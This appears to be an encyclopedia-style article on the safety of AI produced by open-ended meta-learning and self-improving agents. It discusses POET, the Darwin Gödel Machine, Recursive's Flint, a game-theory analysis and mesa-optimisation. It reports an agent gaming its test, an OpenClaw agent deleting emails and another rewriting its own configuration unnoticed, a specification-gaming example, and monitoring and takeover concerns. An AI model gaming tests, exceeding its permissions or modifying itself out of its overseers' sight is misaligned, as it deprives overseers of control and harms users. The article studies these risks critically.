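# Safety and controllability of AI produced by open-ended meta-learning

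## How an outer search builds a learning system

Open-ended meta-learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer search, rather than a team of engineers, designs the AI system. The search tests many learning systems, keeps some and makes new variants of them. Ordinary machine learning looks for a good solution to one task, while meta-learning looks for a system that is good at learning. "Open-ended" means that the search has no fixed end point and is meant to keep producing new and varied results. The usual model is biological evolution, which has run for billions of years and produced, among other things, the human brain.

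Some researchers hope that such a search will one day produce general AI, roughly AI as smart as people or smarter. The prospect also worries people, including some of these researchers. No engineer would have built the resulting system part by part, so people might struggle to understand or steer it. A search that creates many simulated creatures might also create some that can suffer. How serious these worries are depends a good deal on how the search works.

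### Two nested loops

The outer search is the process that varies learning systems, tests them and keeps some of them. An inner learner is a system that the outer search produces and that learns while it runs. Evolution, for example, is an outer search that changed the genes that build squirrel brains over many generations. A single squirrel is an inner learner because it learns where the nuts are this autumn. That knowledge is lost when the squirrel dies.

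The same arrangement fits in two lines of mathematics. Write $\varphi$ for everything the outer search can change, such as the learning rule, and $\theta$ for everything that changes inside the learner as it learns. In the inner loop, the learner starts in some state $\theta_0$ and applies its rule $U_\varphi$ to each new piece of experience $e_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = U_\varphi(\theta_t, e_t)$$

After $T$ steps the learner takes a test in its world $w$ and gets a score $S(\theta_T, w)$. The outer loop looks for the rule whose learners score highest on average over a range $p$ of worlds:

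$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\,[\,S(\theta_T, w)\,]$$

Because the score is measured after learning, a learner that starts badly but improves quickly can beat one that starts well and never improves. The formula does not account for how the learner reached its score, or for what it would do in a world outside the range $p$.

*AI-GAs* (Jeff Clune, 2019) describes two families of methods that fit this pattern. In the first, people fix the learning rule, usually gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a neural network's weights in small steps), and the outer search finds starting weights from which the network can learn a new task quickly. In the second, the inner learner is a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one moment to the next. The outer search sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network works on a new task.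 The network still gets better at the task through changes in its activity, because the weights encode a learning procedure that nobody wrote. On simple tasks, networks of this type have learned when to explore and when to stick with what works.

Clune notes that the outer search need not be evolutionary, although this process looks like evolution. The important feature is that one learning process shapes another. The researchers who trained these recurrent networks on reward-based tasks used policy gradients, which adjust the weights to raise the expected reward.

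### Three pillars

Most AI research follows what Clune calls the "manual" path, in which people choose the architecture (how the parts of a network connect), the learning rule and the training tasks, and the network learns only its weights. Clune divides this path into two phases. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, and Clune's partial list of candidates already includes dozens. They then combine the blocks into one working machine. The second phase could be harder, since a block that works well with some blocks may fail with others, and Clune thinks it might take a team on the scale of the Apollo programme.

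The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, a search that discovers all of this automatically. It rests on three "pillars": searching for architectures, searching for learning rules, and generating the environments in which the learners train. The two loops above cover the first two pillars but take the range of worlds $p$ as given. Generating environments means letting $p$ change too.

Clune offers two main arguments for this route. The first is from the history of the field. For decades, computer vision researchers wrote by hand the features a program should look for, such as edges and textures, but from about 2012, networks that learned their own features overtook these programs. By 2019, an architecture found by a search had the best result on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The second argument is that evolution has already produced intelligence this way on Earth. Clune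 concedes that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", which greatly weakens this argument unless someone finds a version that needs far less. Clune predicted, with high uncertainty, that the search would probably reach general AI first, but that hand-designed systems would stay ahead in the near to middle term. Clune also thought the route carried safety risks of its own.

The environments are the least studied pillar and, in Clune's view, the hardest. Defining intelligence and rewarding the search for producing more of it would give the search no guidance at the start. In an example Clune borrows from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, nobody could breed bacteria into thinkers by selecting those with the best IQ test scores, since all of them would score zero. A reward can also mislead. The microwave oven came out of work on radar, and a programme that paid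 engineers for heating food slightly faster would probably have missed it. Clune therefore favours an open-ended search that keeps producing new challenges along with agents that can meet them, and he expects general intelligence to eventually emerge as a solution to some of those challenges.

### POET: courses and walkers that develop together

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman, Clune et al., 2019) had already provided a small working example, an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while it trains simulated robots to cross them.

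Each robot is a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. A small neural network controls its four joints using 24 numbers about its body and the ground ahead. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points. A few numbers specify each course's stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. POET begins with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three operations.

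1. It makes new courses. POET takes courses on which the walker already scores 200 or more and randomly changes their numbers. It tries a walker on each new course and throws the course away if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Courses unlike the existing ones get priority. When the list is full, at 20 courses in the main experiments, the oldest drop out.
2. It trains each walker on its own course. POET makes 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network, scores them all, and shifts the weights towards the versions that did well.
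3. It attempts transfers. At regular intervals POET tries the walkers from other courses on each course, and if a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

One episode shows why the transfers matter. On the flat course, a walker learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which was good enough there. At round 400, POET created a variant of the course with small stumps and copied the walker to it. The copy kept stumbling, but over several hundred more rounds it learned to stand up and jump. At round 1,175, POET copied this upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one and eventually scored 349. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the crouching walker on the flat course for 3,000 rounds without transfers, it was still crouching at the end and scored 309.

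The wider results also support this. In about half of all rounds of transfer attempts, a walker from another course replaced the current one. In three runs without transfers, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category. Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had invented and solved. On three of these, the best scores in five attempts were only 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers learned to stand still in front of an obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. Training walkers on a series of gradually harder courses leading to the same targets, with an equal computing budget, worked for many of the easier targets but failed on the harder ones. These comparisons somewhat favour POET, since every target was a course it had already solved, and nobody can set a target course for POET in advance.

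POET is also a long way from a full AI-generating algorithm. Its courses can vary only in those few numbers, so it can never produce a door or a game of chess. A follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. POET tests only one of the three pillars, generated environments, because people chose the network's architecture and the training method. The network does not change while the walker is walking, so it is not an inner learner in the full sense.

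### What the experimenters want, what the search rewards, what the agent pursues

The upright gait in POET appeared because it scored well on a course that POET had made at random, although nobody had written that gait into the transfer rule. When useful behaviour arises this indirectly, it helps to distinguish three things that people often treat as one and call "the goal". *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes them using a scheme adapted from earlier work on AI safety.

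The intended goal is what the experimenters want from the search. It includes safety, since people trying to build general AI presumably want to do so without hurting anyone. The selection criterion is what the search rewards, and the agent's own goal is what an inner learner in effect pursues. (Their terms are "ideal objective", "explicit incentives" and "agent incentives".) In the formula above, the selection criterion is the score $S$. The formula does not include the intended goal, and the agent's own goal, if it has one, is somewhere inside the learner that the search produces.

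Human hunger shows how the intended goal, the selection criterion and what the resulting agents pursue can differ. Ecoffet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that someone had run biological evolution with the goal of producing a beneficial general intelligence. The selection criterion was survival and reproduction, which has no direct connection with intelligence, let alone with benefit to anyone. People pursue other things, including food. Eating usually helped our ancestors survive, so hunger worked as a proxy for survival. Hunger has changed little since then, but food is now plentiful in rich countries, where more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

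Experimenters create a gap between the intended goal and the selection criterion when they reward the wrong thing. Ecoffet and colleagues expect this gap to be harder to control in open-ended search than elsewhere. An experimenter who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but one who wants general intelligence from an open-ended search has to guess which conditions might lead to it and reward those. The gap between the selection criterion and the agent's own goal can stay hidden while the agent's environment resembles the one in which the search shaped it, and show up when that environment changes.

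### Agents that rewrite their own code

The walkers in POET are too simple for it to be very useful to describe them as having goals. More recent systems start from large language models, which can already write software, and use them to run part of the search. Early versions used a language model to propose changes to programs but, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), did not change the improvement process itself.

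In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test of how well the changed program does on a set of coding problems.

Their search starts from one coding agent, a language model with a fairly short program around it that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights never change, so only the surrounding program evolves. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes one improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. If the new agent runs and can still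 edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent. Keeping these weaker agents matters for the same reason as transfers in POET. The ancestors of the best agent include two that did worse than their parents, and a search that always built on the current leader would probably have abandoned both.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in open-source software, against 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. The scores depend on the 2024 and early 2025 models inside the agents, so the gains are more informative than the scores themselves. The gains also carried over to a model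 that the search had never used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude 3.5, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. A single run of the search on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Others have since modified this approach. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure computed over an agent's whole lineage.

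The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the human-written step that turns test results into instructions for the next rewrite. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at the test gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible for coding, because self-modification is a coding task, but an agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at modifying itself. To address these limits, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts two agents into a single program: a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program. Because the meta agent is part of the program, it can rewrite itself too.

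On Polyglot this version did about as well as its predecessor, going from 8.4% to 26.7%. It did much better than the unmodified original on two tasks outside coding. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, its score rose from 0 to 0.71. The starting agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format; a coin toss in the right format would have scored about 0.5. In writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Without hand adaptation, the hyperagents roughly matched a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand to these tasks. That version scored 0.59 and 0.348, and the differences were not statistically significant.

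One experiment tested whether the rewriting procedure had itself improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for olympiad mathematics. They reached a score of 0.63, while the original meta agent made no progress. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.62, and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.10, so nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which does the rewriting. The meta agents' additions included a record of past scores and a memory for lessons learned. But when the original and transferred hyperagents could keep rewriting everything for 200 rounds, they ended at 0.61 and 0.64, which was not a significant difference. This suggests that the transfer mostly sped up early progress.

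An outer search varies, tests and keeps. In both systems the agents have taken over much of the varying, and people have held on to the testing and the keeping. The language models stay frozen. People choose the tasks and the scoring, which the agents cannot edit, and with some reason, since an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had gamed its test in a side experiment. In the main experiments people also wrote the rule for choosing parents. In *Hyperagents*, an agent with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children gets the weight

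$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \bar{\alpha})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average score of the three best agents so far, and its chance of selection is proportional to that weight. An agent that scores exactly $\bar{\alpha}$ and already has four children gets 0.10. An agent that scores 0.2 lower and has none gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent.

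Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They list the fixed tasks and the fixed selection process among the obstacles, and suggest that future systems generate their own tasks, as POET generated its courses. In preliminary experiments, they have also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents.

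## The view that the method is more dangerous but worth pursuing

Some of the people who have done most to develop open-ended search think it is a more dangerous way to build AI than the usual one. In his 2019 paper making the case for AI-generating algorithms, Clune argued that they carry extra risks but that society should still invest much more in them.

Clune worried most about a sudden jump, whereas many AI researchers expect slow, predictable progress. A search might run for a long time without producing much of interest, until somebody adds a missing ingredient and the same amount of computing power sets off a runaway process. Whoever adds the ingredient might only find out afterwards. In science fiction, a scientist starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes up to find sentient life in the computer. Clune thought this "far more conceivable" with an AI-generating algorithm than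 with hand-designed AI. He considered it unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first, but he did not rule out a large jump when nobody thought the goal was near.

Existing systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, have improved more gradually. This is only weak evidence against the worry, because Clune's scenario concerns a search that finally has all the right parts, and people still chose the Darwin Gödel Machine's tasks and scoring.

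A search could also produce agents with bad values, because experimenters have less control over what comes out of a search than over something they build part by part. Human intelligence evolved through often brutal competition, and researchers might recreate that competition in the hope of getting the same result. The most successful agents might then be violent, jealous or deceptive, because those traits helped them win. The researchers might not notice that their rules rewarded such behaviour. If ruthless competition were the faster route to general AI, or if people believed it was, some organisations might use it despite the risk.

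AI produced this way would probably also be harder to understand. Engineers who assemble a system from parts know something about what each part does, whereas a search gives them a finished system without that knowledge. Clune partly withdraws this point, because ordinary neural networks are already very hard to understand, and larger ones may be so opaque that some extra opacity makes no difference. He thinks safety depends most on how well people understand AI around the time it becomes very powerful, and that working it out many years later would not help much.

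Clune also asked whether the simulated creatures in such a search might suffer. He thought these concerns made it fair to ask why he was publishing the paper. He wrote that the decision was not easy and that very intelligent people disagreed with it. He believed that technology does more good than harm, although this one might be an exception, and that society can prepare better for a danger it knows about. He also struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity did not invent soon after it became able to. He found it hard to imagine that nobody would take this path if it was the fastest one to general AI.

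These are good reasons to discuss the risks in public, but weaker reasons for the paper's other recommendation that money and researchers move into the field. Someone could agree that the public should know about a dangerous technology and still not want it to arrive sooner.

### Setting the rules of a system of innovation

A year later, Ecoffet and colleagues, including Clune, looked more closely at why control is difficult. In an open-ended search, experimenters set the incentives and the environment, and the products emerge from the process that follows. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, or to an organisation that allocates research funds. A regulator can tax sugar, for example, but cannot decide what the next popular drink will be.

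Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between creativity and control with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share all their findings. This society is inventive, but its scientists may discover and publish better ways to make biological weapons. In the other, a central agency decides who works on what and who may hear about it, which is safer but probably slows progress a great deal. Ecoffet and colleagues do not know how to design a system that gets most of the benefits with little of the risk, and they do not think anyone else does.

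One reason for pessimism is that the starting conditions of an open-ended search are far removed from its eventual products, so a small change to the rules may have unpredictable effects. But there may be higher-level regularities that experimenters could learn to use. Attempts to control living things have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, but the cane toads that people released in Australia wrecked local ecosystems without solving the problem they were meant to solve, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees".

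Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that would help settle the matter while the stakes are still low. In one, researchers run a search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random numbers. If the copies end up with similar agents, the search is fairly predictable. In another, researchers give a controller program an exact statement of the intended goal. The controller chooses the selection criterion, and researchers train the controller according to how well the resulting agents meet the goal. This would show whether anyone can steer such a search at all, but not how to write down the intended goal, which is also difficult.

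### Whether agents should outgrow their selection criterion

Ecoffet and colleagues also make an unusual argument about what experimenters should want. Human reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce. People then used it to ask where their desires came from and whether they were worth following, and built cultures and institutions with other aims. A society that cared only about maximising reproduction would get rid of creativity, love and justice as inefficient. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that "nearly everything of moral worth" came from people going beyond evolution's selection criterion.

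If a search produced an agent that pursued its selection criterion perfectly, the agent would resemble a person who cared about nothing except having descendants. In open-ended search, the criterion is only a rough stand-in for what the experimenters want, so it may be better if agents develop goals beyond it. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore disagree with much work on AI safety, which treats any gap between what a system is rewarded for and what it pursues as a danger.

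The usual reason for seeing danger is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal. In the standard example, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could understand that the goal is trivial and still turn the whole planet into paperclips. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that the thesis has fairly strong philosophical support. They note that humans have partly outgrown their inborn desires, but they do not promise that an artificial agent would.

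Much then depends on what values an agent would adopt if it did outgrow its criterion, which may depend on whether moral realism is true. Moral realism is the view that some ethical claims are true regardless of anyone's opinion. If it is correct, agents that reason well might reach the same moral conclusions as people do, much as mathematicians working separately can arrive at the same theorem. Ecoffet and colleagues treat this as an open question. Even if moral realism is true, an agent could know that cruelty is wrong and not care. If it is false, there is less reason to expect agents that outgrow their criterion to develop values that people would like.

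The argument is convincing as a warning against tying an agent to a crude criterion, but less so as a case against alignment, since most people who work on alignment want AI to share the intended goal rather than the criterion. Humans are also judging their own values here. They approve of love and justice partly because their species came to value them, just as a species that had outgrown evolution and devoted itself to paperclips would presumably approve of paperclips.

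### Keeping people able to follow

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, are more hopeful that safety and open-endedness can go together. They worked at Google DeepMind, and their hope rests partly on how they define the term. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of artefacts, such as aircraft designs or game strategies, and tries to predict the later ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artefact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is some $T'$ further on for which

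$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An observer who stops learning at $t$ will therefore always meet something more surprising later. The system is learnable if, whenever $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that seeing more of the past always helps. An open-ended system has both properties. A television showing random noise does not, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise there is nothing new to learn. A television that keeps jumping between unrelated channels also fails, because the earlier channels are no help in predicting the next one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, passes. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, and people could improve by studying them.

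On this definition, a system that people can no longer learn from has stopped being open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that keeping people able to understand and guide the system is part of making it useful as well as safe, and that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together. They suggest using AI to explain what the system has produced, designing systems to teach their human observers, and having systems alert people to unexpected and important results. They admit that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

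But the definition does not make a system stop when people can no longer follow it. Hughes and colleagues themselves point out that a superhuman AI, with a better memory than ours, might find its own output open-ended long after humans had stopped doing so. People can also learn from a system's output without understanding the system. For example, Go players can copy AlphaGo's moves without knowing how its network chose them.

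### The call for safety before deployment

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt nearly the same definition in *Position*, a revised version of a 2025 paper, but conclude more cautiously that safety work has to come before anyone deploys open-ended agents. They argue mainly that passing a safety test once is not enough, because the test covers what a system has produced so far, and novelty makes its later products harder to predict.

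They put this in symbols. Let $h(A)$ be the harm an artefact does and $M_t$ what the observer has learned by time $t$. The estimated risk is

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[\,h(A) \mid M_t\,]$$

and an artefact is acceptable if its estimated risk is no more than some threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails if an artefact from time $t'$ passes, with $R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon$, but one from a later time $t^*$ does not, with $R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$. Strictly speaking, this describes the easier case. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time $t$, so the observer can already tell that the later artefact is too risky. The case that people worry about more is the one where the estimate stays low and turns out to be wrong.

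Sheth and colleagues also describe an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that users can extend with add-on skills. Within 60 days of launch it reportedly had more than 300,000 users and over 5,400 skills in its community registry, where a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after its working memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

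The second incident is good evidence that a self-modifying agent can drift unnoticed. But neither agent was running an open-ended search, and Sheth and colleagues present agents like these as precursors. The emails disappeared because the agent lost an instruction, which has little to do with novelty. These examples don't establish the triangle either. The add-on registry grew fast and was insecure, but better checks on the add-ons might have made it safer without slowing its growth much.

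Their practical suggestions do not depend on the triangle. Monitors that take little compute could screen everything a system produces and pass suspicious cases to more capable reviewers. Developers could limit how much each new artefact may differ from the last, and keep the system from acting in the real world while oversight methods improve. Governments could require audits of sufficiently capable systems. Sheth and colleagues are less clear about how much development they would delay in the meantime. They first write that people must address the risks "before further development", and later that they do not want development "broadly constrained".

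### Clune's company and his defence of it

Clune has since gone beyond recommending the research and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive), a startup that aims to build self-improving AI. According to *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026), investors have put $650 million into the company at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Recursive released its first model, Flint, in October 2026 for coding.

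Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes how the company made Flint, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The company's "Eureka Machine" proposes ideas, carries them out, tests them and uses the results to decide what to try next, so it is an outer search run by AI. To design the network, it started from a layout with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and tried many alternatives before arriving at 40 billion, with 2.5 billion active. It later compressed the network's output layer much further than engineers usually do, and the compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the original. The Eureka Machine helped with nearly every part of Flint, and a small team of people and agents finished the model in under four months.

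This is not the runaway process described in Clune's 2019 paper. People worked alongside the system, and Flint may need more guidance than larger coding models. But Recursive has a much more ambitious goal. It wants a research process that improves with each model it produces and eventually leads to superintelligence. Constantin (2026) notes in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that some researchers fear such a process could slip out of human control.

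Clune says he shares the concern, and writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he has lost sleep over the question on many nights. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence are likely to outweigh the risks, and that it could cure all diseases, give everyone a nearly free personal education and provide what people need without further damage to the planet. He also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe. He was more tentative in 2019, when he wrote that society should prepare for the risks *if* the technology was inevitable.

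His third reason is that open-ended search can itself make AI safer. One example is Rainbow Teaming, which some of Recursive's staff worked on. It uses an evolutionary algorithm and language models to produce a wide variety of prompts that make a model misbehave, so that developers can find and fix its weaknesses. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, had earlier suggested that searches designed to produce variety could expose rare but serious failures that developers would otherwise miss. By then, researchers had already evolved images that a neural network confidently identified as objects they looked nothing like.

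This is probably the most concrete of Clune's reasons. But developers can use such a method on ordinary models, so its value is a reason to develop open-ended testing tools but not, by itself, to build AI that improves itself. Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can make models more robust, but reply that the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict. Clune promises that Recursive will put safety first and expand its safety work "as needed", but he does not name a result that would lead the company to stop.

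### Socher's reasons for calm

Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, sounds much less worried. At a conference in San Francisco on 7 December 2026, he dismissed the idea that self-improving AI would suddenly start building endless robots. Self-improvement is a matter of degree, he said, and even a factory full of robots needs computing power and a supply chain. He also expected the market to restrain AI, because a company that had spent billions on a badly misaligned AI would turn it off. He argued that a pause in AI development would mainly help whoever was in the lead, that other countries would not slow down until they were in the lead themselves, and that a real ban would require totalitarian surveillance.

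The supply chain argument is a fair answer to the story about robots, but it does not help much with harm done by software. According to Lichtenberg, Socher himself said that AI that people ask to hack will get better and better at it, and called this "a major issue". The market argument depends on the company noticing the problem, losing money from the harm, and still being able to turn the AI off. The pause argument may be right about the leaders' motives, but Recursive also stands to gain if nobody slows down.

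Socher's most relevant claim is that people at Recursive have enough control because they define the rewards and the environments. One of his own examples suggests they may not. He said that if an AI is told to raise a company's customer satisfaction score, the quickest way is to create a million bots that call the service line and give top ratings. If it is then limited to real customers, it gives out a $1,000 gift certificate for every call. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the selection criterion in a way that defeats the intended goal. People defined the reward both times, and the corrected version still failed. Ecoffet and colleagues described this difficulty, and it arose here with a goal much simpler than general intelligence.

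### Does inevitability justify going ahead?

Clune's argument that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway depends on how developers respond to one another, so it is well suited to game theory. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, imagines two players, such as companies or countries, who each decide whether to start a process of self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1, but the process also causes expected damage $r$, which falls on both players equally, whoever started it.

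In one version of the game, a second process adds no further danger. This could be because either all such processes end in disaster or none do, and nobody knows which. Each player then loses $r$ if anyone starts a process, no matter how many players do. With $r = 3/2$, the payoffs are as follows, with your own listed first.

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
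| **You hold back** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

A player whose rival starts does better to start too, because the damage comes either way and starting at least brings the benefit (−1/2 rather than −3/2). If the rival holds back, it is better to hold back as well (0 rather than −1/2). Both outcomes are stable because neither player can gain by changing course alone, but both players are better off if nobody starts. Conitzer thinks this game is closer than the more familiar prisoner's dilemma to what people mean when they say that the other side will do it anyway.

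The table also shows how sure of this you would need to be. Suppose you think your rival will start with probability $q$. Starting gives you $1-r$ whatever the rival does, and holding back gives you $-rq$ on average, so starting is better only if

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

For $r = 3/2$, a probability of just over one third is enough, but for $r = 10$ it has to be more than 90%. The greater the danger, the surer you have to be that the rival will go ahead before that can justify doing so yourself. This belief can also be partly self-fulfilling, since every developer who starts gives the others more reason to expect that their rivals will go ahead.

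In the other version, the dangers add up, so that two processes do twice the damage of one. Starting changes your payoff by $1-r$ whatever your rival does. If $r$ is above 1, starting leaves you worse off even if your rival is certain to go ahead, so inevitability does not justify it. If $r$ is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by starting but both would do better if they could agree not to. With $r = 3/4$, for example, both end up with −1/2 instead of 0. If $r$ is below 1/2, both gain even when both start. Conitzer suspects that the truth is somewhere between the two versions.

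Inevitability alone therefore justifies Clune's decision only if the danger is fairly small, or if another developer adds little to a danger that is almost certain to exist anyway. The game leaves out Clune's further argument that a careful developer might reduce $r$ for everybody. That could happen if Recursive found safety methods that its rivals then adopted. The reduction would have to be larger than any danger the company added, and so far there is little evidence either way.

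Nobody knows the value of $r$, either. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group, at an event run by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. The members' suggestions ranged from fixing security holes in software to making sure that the AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe. Conitzer says they were picturing very different outcomes: a more powerful version of today's AI, an AI that ran factories and robots by itself, or one whose thinking people could not follow at all. Recursive's website describes its staff as pioneering "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Conitzer responds that nobody can call the process safe without understanding its risks.

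## The view that evolved agents will not want what they were selected for

In Conitzer's game, the size of the damage $r$ depends largely on what the resulting AI pursues. One influential forecast of its goals starts from human evolution, the only search known to have produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who spread their genes, yet people today use contraception and drink diet cola. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that selecting a mind for one thing tends to produce a mind that wants other things, and that this becomes dangerous when the mind is an AI much smarter than people.

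### What natural selection favours

Most female honeybees never reproduce. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, describes why such animals look like a problem for evolutionary theory, which holds that traits exist because they help organisms survive and reproduce. The biologist William Hamilton addressed this problem in the 1960s by proposing that an organism can also spread its genes by helping relatives, who carry many of the same genes.

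Inclusive genetic fitness measures how far an organism spreads its genes by both routes. It counts the offspring that the organism has through its own efforts, plus the extra offspring that its relatives have thanks to its help, weighted by how closely related they are. As Frank (2013) explains, natural selection favours helping a relative when

$$rB > C$$

where $r$ now stands for relatedness, $B$ for the relative's extra offspring and $C$ for the offspring that the helper gives up. A full sister has a relatedness of one half because, as Yudkowsky puts it in the 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, she has a 50% chance of sharing any genetic variation that you carry. A tendency to give up one child for a sister's sake will therefore spread only if she gains more than two.

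Birch and Okasha (2015) discuss the idea that organisms should *appear* designed to maximise inclusive fitness. An organism can look built to spread its genes without having any notion of genes. No human had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the 20th century.

### The argument in steps

The forecast has four premises.

1. Over a very large number of generations, natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness.
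2. It produced human minds that reason and plan, but they do so in pursuit of proxies for fitness, such as sweet food, sex and status.
3. When circumstances changed, people used their intelligence to get more of these proxies, often at the expense of fitness.
4. An outer search for AI would resemble natural selection in the respects that led to this result.

On this view, an outer search will probably produce capable agents that pursue proxies for the selection criterion, and these agents will act against that criterion once their circumstances change.

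The human evidence bears on the second and third premises. Contraception is the most familiar example. Our ancestors evolved to enjoy sex because it led to children who carried their genes, and contraception lets people have sex without having children. This shows that people can want sex without wanting to reproduce. Contraception may not always lower fitness, though, since couples also use it to space out births, and parents with few children may be able to look after them better.

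Falling birth rates also support this view. In many rich countries, people have too few children to replace themselves, although they could feed more. Soares cites this decline in an interview on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He also suggests a more direct test. If people cared only about reproduction, they would compete to become sperm and egg donors as hard as they compete for university places. This is probably the best evidence, because a man can father many children through a sperm bank with little effort, and most men never consider it.

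Diet, which Ecoffet and colleagues used as their example, is weaker evidence. According to *Human Behavioral Ecology*, an appendix to an anthropology textbook, a taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce. People now also satisfy that taste with sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy. But *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that natural selection favoured reproduction, and calories only as a means to it. Where obesity threatens health and fertility more than hunger does, sucralose may increase people's evolutionary fitness. The example shows that a desire can stop tracking what it once tracked, but not that this reduces people's fitness.

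Together these examples are strong evidence that people do not maximise their fitness, although some critics reply that humans have still been extremely successful at spreading their genes. Because the examples all come from one species, they show that a search *can* produce a mind with goals other than its selection criterion, but not how often this would happen. To make a forecast about AI from them, we need to explain why it happened in humans.

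### Why a search might produce agents with goals

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) offer such an account in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They illustrate it with evolution but say they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, so their more careful arguments do not rest on it.

They first distinguish being an optimiser from being the product of one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well because somebody searched for a design that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. An optimiser, in their sense, searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on a goal represented inside it. A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser that another optimiser has produced ("mesa" is Greek for "below", as "meta" is for "above"). Plants are more like bottle caps, because they follow fixed routines that natural selection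 has tuned. Humans are mesa-optimisers, at least some of the time.

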